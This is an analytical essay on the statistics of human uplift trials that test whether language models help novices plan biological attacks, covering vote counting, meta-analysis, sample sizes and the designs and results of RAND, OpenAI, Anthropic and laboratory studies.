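Peppin and colleagues summarised the first three of these trials in December 2024, along with a 2023 classroom exercise that had no internet-only arm. They wrote in their table's caption that every study with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk". But RAND's estimate was a decrease, and the table itself lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear. They then concluded that current models do not "meaningfully increase the risk" that someone could plan and carry out an attack. They also quoted the biotechnology commission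 in support, so RAND's twelve teams are counted twice.

Peppin and colleagues rightly acknowledge that the studies were small and exploratory, and they call for more rigorous ones. But studies too weak to establish that models are dangerous also can't establish that the risk wasn't meaningfully higher.

### Why counting null results misleads

In vote counting, reviewers sort studies into "significant" and "not significant" and see which group is larger. This method fails when most of the studies have low power.

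Suppose that four libraries each run the trial from the first section, with 32 volunteers per arm, and that the chatbot really adds 7 points. Each trial then has about a 30% chance of a significant result. The number of significant results follows the binomial distribution:

| Significant results out of four | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7⁴ = 24% |
| 1 | 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 41% |
| 2 | 6 × 0.3² × 0.7² = 26% |
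| 3 | 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 8% |
| 4 | 0.3⁴ = 1% |

There is a 65% chance that at least three of the four trials are null and only an 8% chance that most are significant, so a reviewer who goes by the majority will nearly always miss the effect.

As trials are added, a reviewer who counts votes becomes more certain of the wrong answer. With 20 such trials, the chance that most are significant falls to about 2%, because the share of significant results gets closer to 30% as the number of trials grows. The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin, who helped develop modern methods for combining studies, described this problem in 1980.

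The null results from RAND and OpenAI are together weak evidence against an effect of half a standard deviation. If models had improved performance by that much in both trials, RAND's trial would still have had about an 88% chance of a null result, and OpenAI's five corrected tests of experts' accuracy would have had at least a two-thirds chance of all being null. If the trials were independent, the chance of both being null would be roughly 60% or more.

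Null results are still some evidence that the chatbot doesn't help. Four in a row have an 81% chance (0.95⁴) if it has no effect and a 24% chance if it adds 7 points, a ratio of 3.4. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 77%. But this calculation uses only whether each result was significant and ignores the differences the trials observed, which can favor the 7-point effect.

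### What pooling the trials would need

A meta-analysis uses those gaps. It averages the estimated effects, giving each trial a weight that depends on its precision:

pooled effect = sum of (effect / standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 / standard error²)

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of (1 / standard error²))

Suppose the gaps at the four libraries are 4, 9, 6 and 9 points, each with a standard error of 5. A gap must reach 9.8 points to be significant, so all four results are null. The pooled gap is 7 points, with a standard error of 5/√4 = 2.5. This puts it 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.005 and a 95% interval from 2.1 to 11.9. Together, the four null results are fairly strong evidence that the chatbot works, as the mostly null trials of clot-dissolving drugs were for those drugs when doctors combined them. The observed gaps are about 50 times as likely if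 the chatbot adds 7 points as if it does nothing, whereas counting only the null verdicts favoured "useless" by 3.4 to 1.

Pooling requires an effect estimate and a standard error from every trial. RAND's can be worked out from its published scores, and OpenAI's can be partly reconstructed from footnote C, its remark that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. The table assumes that the footnote refers to the experts and that students' scores varied as much as theirs:

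| Comparison | Effect (SD, recomputed) | Standard error (SD) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, both models | −0.25 | 0.61 | 10% |
| OpenAI, experts | at least 0.48 | 0.28 | 45% |
| OpenAI, students | at least 0.14 | 0.28 | 45% |

With the lowest values for OpenAI, the two "null" trials together suggest a slight uplift of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from −0.06 to 0.56. RAND's trial gets only a tenth of the weight because it has just a dozen data points, whereas a vote count would weight the two trials equally.

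The pooled figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much language models help attackers. The two trials scored different kinds of work, and some participants used models that refused requests while others used models that didn't. Team scores may also vary less than individual scores, which would make the same practical gain look larger in standard deviations. A meta-analyst would normally allow the true effect to differ between trials, but two or three trials are too few to estimate how much it differs. OpenAI may also have chosen total accuracy after seeing the data.

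A better meta-analysis would need trials with the same main outcome, chosen in advance, and a published average, standard deviation and number of data points for each arm. It would also need every trial that developers had run, including unpublished ones. Anthropic and Meta could make their 2024 results usable by releasing a few numbers that would not help anyone build a weapon.

### One contractor, several trials

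The pooling formula assumes that the trials' errors are independent, which is doubtful here because Gryphon Scientific worked on at least three of the four trials. For RAND's trial, it supplied some of the researchers and two of the eight adjudicators, and helped design and run the exercise. For OpenAI's, it wrote and graded the tasks and trained the participants. Peppin and colleagues list it as the outside partner for the Claude 3 trial.

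Few organisations have the expertise for this work, so the overlap is understandable, and nothing published suggests that Gryphon favoured a particular result. But if its specialists shared a mistaken view of what makes an answer useful to an attacker, the same mistake could affect every trial they worked on, and more trials with the same contractor would not average it out.

The four libraries can show how much this matters. Suppose that one historian writes the marking guide for all of them, and that a flaw in the guide shifts every library's gap by the same unknown amount, typically about 3 points. The standard error of the pooled gap is then

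√(5²/4 + 3²) = 3.9 points

instead of 2.5. The 7-point gap is now only 1.8 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. Even with a thousand libraries, the standard error could not fall below 3 points. A trial with different task writers and graders would therefore add more to the evidence than another of the same size from the same contractor.

### What developers have said since 2025

Both companies now treat the risk as much more serious than the 2024 headlines suggested. Anthropic says it adopted stronger safeguards in 2025 because its models' scores on its own evaluations were rising.

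OpenAI took a similar approach. Fortune reported in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level of its safety framework. In a post about its preparations, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. In July it applied the high-risk classification to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that level.

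In 2024 OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-4's uplift was meaningful. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company knows from its own evaluations that advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows". This statement is about biology in general, not weapons, but the document also explains that capabilities useful to medicine have implications for security. OpenAI plans to give its strongest biology tools to vetted institutions first.

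*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also by RAND researchers, gives a very different assessment, stating that models can already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". It bases this on examples of what models can do. Mouton and colleagues designed their 2024 trial to avoid judging risk by individual examples, so the newer paper did not repeat that trial and get the opposite result. By August 2026, another RAND report had proposed nine strategies to reduce the risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

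The 2024 trials may still be right about the models they tested. RAND used models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A confidence interval for the uplift from those models places no limit on the uplift from later ones, even in a trial with thousands of participants. Mouton and colleagues called it "an open question" whether their finding would last, because they hadn't measured how far attack planning was beyond the models' abilities.

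Even so, researchers continued to use the old results to describe current models. Peppin and colleagues presented their review at a conference in late June 2025, days after OpenAI's warning about its upcoming models. In the published version, they kept the same table and still concluded that "current" language models did not meaningfully increase the risk. The newest model in the table was Claude 3, which Anthropic had released 15 months earlier.

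## What kind of trial could support a reassuring conclusion?

For a trial to support a reassuring conclusion, its organisers would have to state beforehand how much uplift would worry them and collect enough data to rule out that much. RAND and OpenAI did neither. Ruling out a medium-sized effect takes about 50 people per group, and ruling out a small one takes about 310. Good design can reduce those numbers several-fold, but some later trials still gave no clear answer because they were too small or their tasks were too hard.

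### How many people does it take?

The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs in each of two equal groups to have 80% power at the usual 5% cut-off, if each person provides one score:

| True effect | Two-sided test (recomputed) | One-sided test (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 310 |
| 0.5 SD | 64 | 50 |
| 0.8 SD | 26 | 20 |
| Success rate rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 1,800 |

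The last row uses the formula for comparing two rates:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The required sample is so large because successes are rare. Even with 2,300 people per group, only about 23 would succeed without the model and 46 with it.

For the first three rows, the one-sided column also gives the number of people needed to exclude an effect of that size if the model has no effect. Excluding a doubling from 1% takes about 1,200 people per group. The trial needs more people if the model helps a little. For example, excluding an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 50 people per group if the model has no effect, but about 140 if the true uplift is 0.2.

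*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND working paper, is based on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, which is enough to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. Only three had more than 1,000. The paper's list of nine challenges includes choosing a control group and keeping the model unchanged during a study, but not statistical power. According to a footnote, the interviewees' problems concerned defining and generalising effects, not estimating them. The omission of power is surprising, because so much of the doubt about the 2024 trials comes from their size.

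### Getting more information from each person

Naming one main outcome in advance doesn't require extra participants. OpenAI corrected for multiple tests, probably 50, and therefore needed about two and a half times as many people as it would have for a single test. Gupta and colleagues also recommend fixing the criteria beforehand, after their study for Amazon. The main outcome must also be one that the model could plausibly change, or the trial will be committed to an insensitive test.

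Adjusting for a baseline measurement, such as a score on a practice task, can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. If the baseline explains a share R² of the variation in final scores, the adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − R². R² is the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number, while one of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. Organisers must take the measurement before anyone gets the model, since otherwise the adjustment could remove part of the model's effect.

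Giving each person several tasks averages out some of the luck in individual scores. If a person does k tasks, and scores on different tasks have a correlation of r, then

variance of a person's average = variance of one score × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If participants' scores on different tasks correlate at r = 0.3, giving each person five tasks provides the same statistical power as recruiting 2.3 times as many people to do one task each. Giving each person 20 tasks is equivalent to recruiting three times as many. The gain can't exceed 3.3 times, however many tasks people do, because extra tasks don't reduce the variation caused by lasting differences in ability. A mixed model can use repeated tasks in the same way even when some people skip a few.

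Blocking, or randomising within groups of similar people, improves precision only if the groups differ on something that affects scores. Hong and colleagues randomised separately within morning and afternoon sessions to manage laboratory space, which probably added little precision. Having many blocks also helps. Comparing cells within RAND's four scenarios lowered the standard error but raised the cut-off for statistical significance to 3.18 standard errors. With 20 scenarios, the cut-off would have been 2.09.

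### What teams and dropouts cost

A trial of three-person teams like RAND's needs three times as many people as one in which everyone works alone to reach the same statistical power, unless team scores vary less than individual ones. Teams may still be the right choice if the threat comes from a group, but the organisers have to budget for any extra participants.

Dropouts also reduce power. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of 153 people (16%) left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. If dropouts get no benefit from a model, the average benefit shrinks by 16%, and the trial needs 1/0.84² = 1.4 times as many people. Excluding dropouts would avoid this loss, but people who persist with a model may differ from those who persist without one, so the comparison would no longer be properly randomized.

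The next table shows how these choices add up for a trial that aims to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations on each task:

| Design | People per group (recomputed) |
|---|---|
| One task each, two-sided test | 390 |
| Test only for improvement | 310 |
| Average five tasks per person | 136 |
| Adjust for a baseline test that explains half the remaining variation | 68 |
| Allow for 16% dropout | 97 |
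| Use teams of three | 290 |

The first four rows show that good design could cut the total number of people needed to detect a small effect from 780 to about 140, which is still more than the 100 people OpenAI recruited across its two cohorts. The assumption about the baseline test is optimistic, since the test would have to capture most of the lasting differences in ability.

### A laboratory trial of 153 novices

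Hong and colleagues appear to have planned their trial much more carefully than RAND or OpenAI did. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, novices worked alone in a laboratory on five harmless tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The preregistered main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

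The team expected 18.8% of people to succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test takes about 75 people per arm. But the work turned out to be far harder than the pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and only nine people completed the sequence:

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
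| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Forecasters' expectation | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | | | −10 to +7 points (recomputed) | 0.24 to 2.62 |

This null result excludes both the gain the team planned for and the gain forecasters expected, but only when the effect is measured in percentage points. Models could still have multiplied the success rate by up to 2.6, so neither gain is excluded when the effect is measured as a ratio. The ratio may matter more for estimating risk, since real attackers probably start from a low chance of success.

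After the trial, the team calculated that the study had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. The calculation took only the internet-only success rate from the data and assumed the size of the effect, so it avoids the "observed power" fallacy. With the same 6.6% internet-only success rate, a trial would need about 250 people per arm for 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate in a one-sided test.

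The team also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio was above one. The shared upper limit of 2.62 is a coincidence. The estimate is higher than the observed 0.79 partly because it draws on tasks that more people completed. The result is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would, because the team chose this one after seeing how few people had succeeded.

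The cell culture results show how dropouts can matter. Among everyone randomised, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The team did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task required a different skill.

Preregistration prevented the team from picking a favorable result after seeing the data, but it couldn't fix the low statistical power that came from using a main outcome almost nobody achieved. A larger pilot might have revealed this problem, and a main outcome based on how far participants progressed would have been less prone to it.

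### A large gain among 57 novices

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks that is sometimes credited to Arora and colleagues. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

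The estimate is nearly six standard errors from no effect, partly because the effect was large and partly because the design gave the study far more precision than 57 people normally would. Ten participants without science backgrounds each did many tasks over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The published task counts imply that these ten gave about 390 of the study's roughly 450 answers. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

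When the same person works both with and without a model, differences in ability largely cancel out. Here is how much that helps in a trial of only ten people, if scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3:

| Design | Minimum detectable effect (recomputed) |
|---|---|
| One task each, five people per arm | 2.0 SD |
| 40 tasks each, five people per arm | 1.1 SD |
| 40 tasks each, half with a model and half without | 0.23 SD |

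The last figure assumes that everyone benefits equally. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 0.4, because ten people are a small sample of possible users, and adding tasks can't fix that. In their analysis of how participants worked, Zhang and colleagues describe a mixed model that lets the effect differ from person to person, but they give much less detail about the model behind the 4.16.

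Alternation has other weaknesses. People may remember what a model taught them and use it on a later task without the model, which would make the model look less useful. The ten people also alternated in a fixed pattern instead of a random order. Still, a null result from this design would have been informative. With the same precision and no observed difference, the 95% interval would have ruled out the model multiplying the odds of a correct answer by more than about 1.6.

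### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Unlike RAND and OpenAI, Anthropic published margins for its 2025 planning trial. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and those given a model used a version without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

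The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and people using a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Every participant made at least one critical error, so higher scores did not mean workable plans.

The groups apparently had only eight to ten people each. Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%, but doesn't say whether the second number is the standard deviation of individual scores or the standard error of the average. The difference is important:

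| 90% interval for the ratio, with nine people per group (recomputed) | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| If ± means standard deviation | 1.9 to 3.7 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| If ± means standard error | 1.1 to 27 | 0.7 to 18 |

If it means the standard deviation, the Sonnet 4 trial is a rare one that supports a reassuring conclusion, because the whole interval lies below the 2.8 margin. If it means the standard error, the trial rules out almost nothing. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, though it also relied on other tests.

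For Opus 4, the observed ratio was below the margin, but Anthropic said the result was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was the right conclusion under either reading of ±. Even if ± means the standard deviation and the averages stayed the same, a trial would need more than 80 people per group to bring the upper limit below 2.8.

If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached the upper threshold of five times the control group's average, because a control average of 25% limits the ratio to four. Anthropic gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold but doesn't define the term.

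### Newer models, not just better trials

These positive results do not show that the 2024 trials missed an effect. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, while the later trials tested models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which may have been more useful. Anthropic's figures fit that explanation, since the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times under the same updated rubric. But with groups this small, the differences between Anthropic's models are also uncertain.

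To find out whether the 2024 trials missed an effect, researchers would have to test the 2023 models again in a more sensitive trial, and the result would be mostly of historical interest. A more pressing problem is that models can change during a trial. Participants in the eight-week laboratory study got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Paskov and colleagues propose keeping fixed versions of models for research. This would make clear what a trial had measured, but the result would still go out of date.

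### Reporting enough for others to check

To check a reassuring claim, a reader needs the organisers' margin and the basic statistics for each arm. Anthropic did not define its "±", and the conclusion can change depending on what it means. Some studies may never be public. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to appear because of security or commercial concerns.

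Reporting standards could help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria in six categories, which developers can use as a checklist. But according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), its first version focuses on benchmarks, in which models answer a fixed set of questions. Reports of human trials also need details such as how many people dropped out and whether the organisers chose the main outcome in advance.

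### Cost and exposure

The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time (153 people attending an average of 37 four-hour sessions). A version with 250 people per group would take about 74,000 hours. Written tasks are much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour. At $50, a five-hour trial with 2,300 people per group would cost about $1.2 million in wages. Experts with doctorates would probably cost more, and OpenAI also had to pay for software and security.

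Few developers run such trials, even at a smaller scale. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had tested earlier models.

Money may not be the main obstacle for the largest companies. OpenAI was also worried about information hazards, the harm that could come from spreading dangerous knowledge. Each repeat of the trial teaches a new group of people more about making biological threats, and other developers' trials add to the total. OpenAI therefore kept the number of participants as low as it thought it could without undermining the study. It also checked their criminal records, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and based each task on a different agent and process so that the answers wouldn't combine into one plan.

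A trial with enough statistical power to detect a rise from 1% to 2% would have to give such tasks to 4,600 people. If even one of them misused the knowledge, the trial could do more harm than it prevented. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the risk is a good reason to get more information from each participant before recruiting more people.

Developers could expose fewer people to dangerous tasks by sharing a control group. Three separate trials with 100 people per arm need 600 people, while one trial with three models and a common internet-only arm needs 400. Developers could also use harmless tasks that require similar skills, as the laboratory trial did, but readers must then judge how well success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one.

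### The case against aiming for significance

Some researchers think that uplift studies shouldn't focus on statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

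On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet-only group and four in the ChatGPT group, and the final laboratory test confirmed success for two and three people, respectively. The team acknowledges that the study was underpowered. With five people per group, even a one-sided exact test is significant only if the groups differ by at least four successes.

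Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense here. They would rather record how an AI model changes what people do at each step. For example, while preparing the study, they found that a version of ChatGPT that could process video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This observation, which a p-value would not have provided, led them to suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment.

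This is a good argument for collecting detailed observations, but a claim that uplift is small is about quantity, so it still needs statistical power. Watching ten people can show that an obstacle exists, but not how often people would get past it. The team also says that regulators don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from these studies, yet seven months earlier Anthropic had used an uplift trial to help decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed.

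The team's alternative rule for sample size has a similar weakness. The team suggests dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt, so a 1% chance of giving up calls for about 100 people with the model. The stated aim is to detect success that happens about 1% of the time, but 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

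Its advice on tasks is more useful. It recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because there is no room to measure uplift if most of the control group succeeds. But tasks can also be too hard, as in the larger laboratory trial, where hardly anyone succeeded in either arm. The team's proposal to divide the work into independent segments would help with both problems. Someone who fails one segment could still attempt the next, so every participant would provide data on every stage.

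Researchers can also use a randomised trial to study why models help or fail to help. Hong and colleagues logged participants' searches and their questions to the models. On one task, people with models made their first request for materials sooner than those with only the internet, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. That comparison, which needs an internet-only arm, helps to explain where the models fell short.

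Full trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that a consortium run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helps, and build automated tests for those points. Developers could then run the tests on each release. But the tests would need to be checked regularly against new human trials, because people may learn to use later models in ways that the original participants did not.
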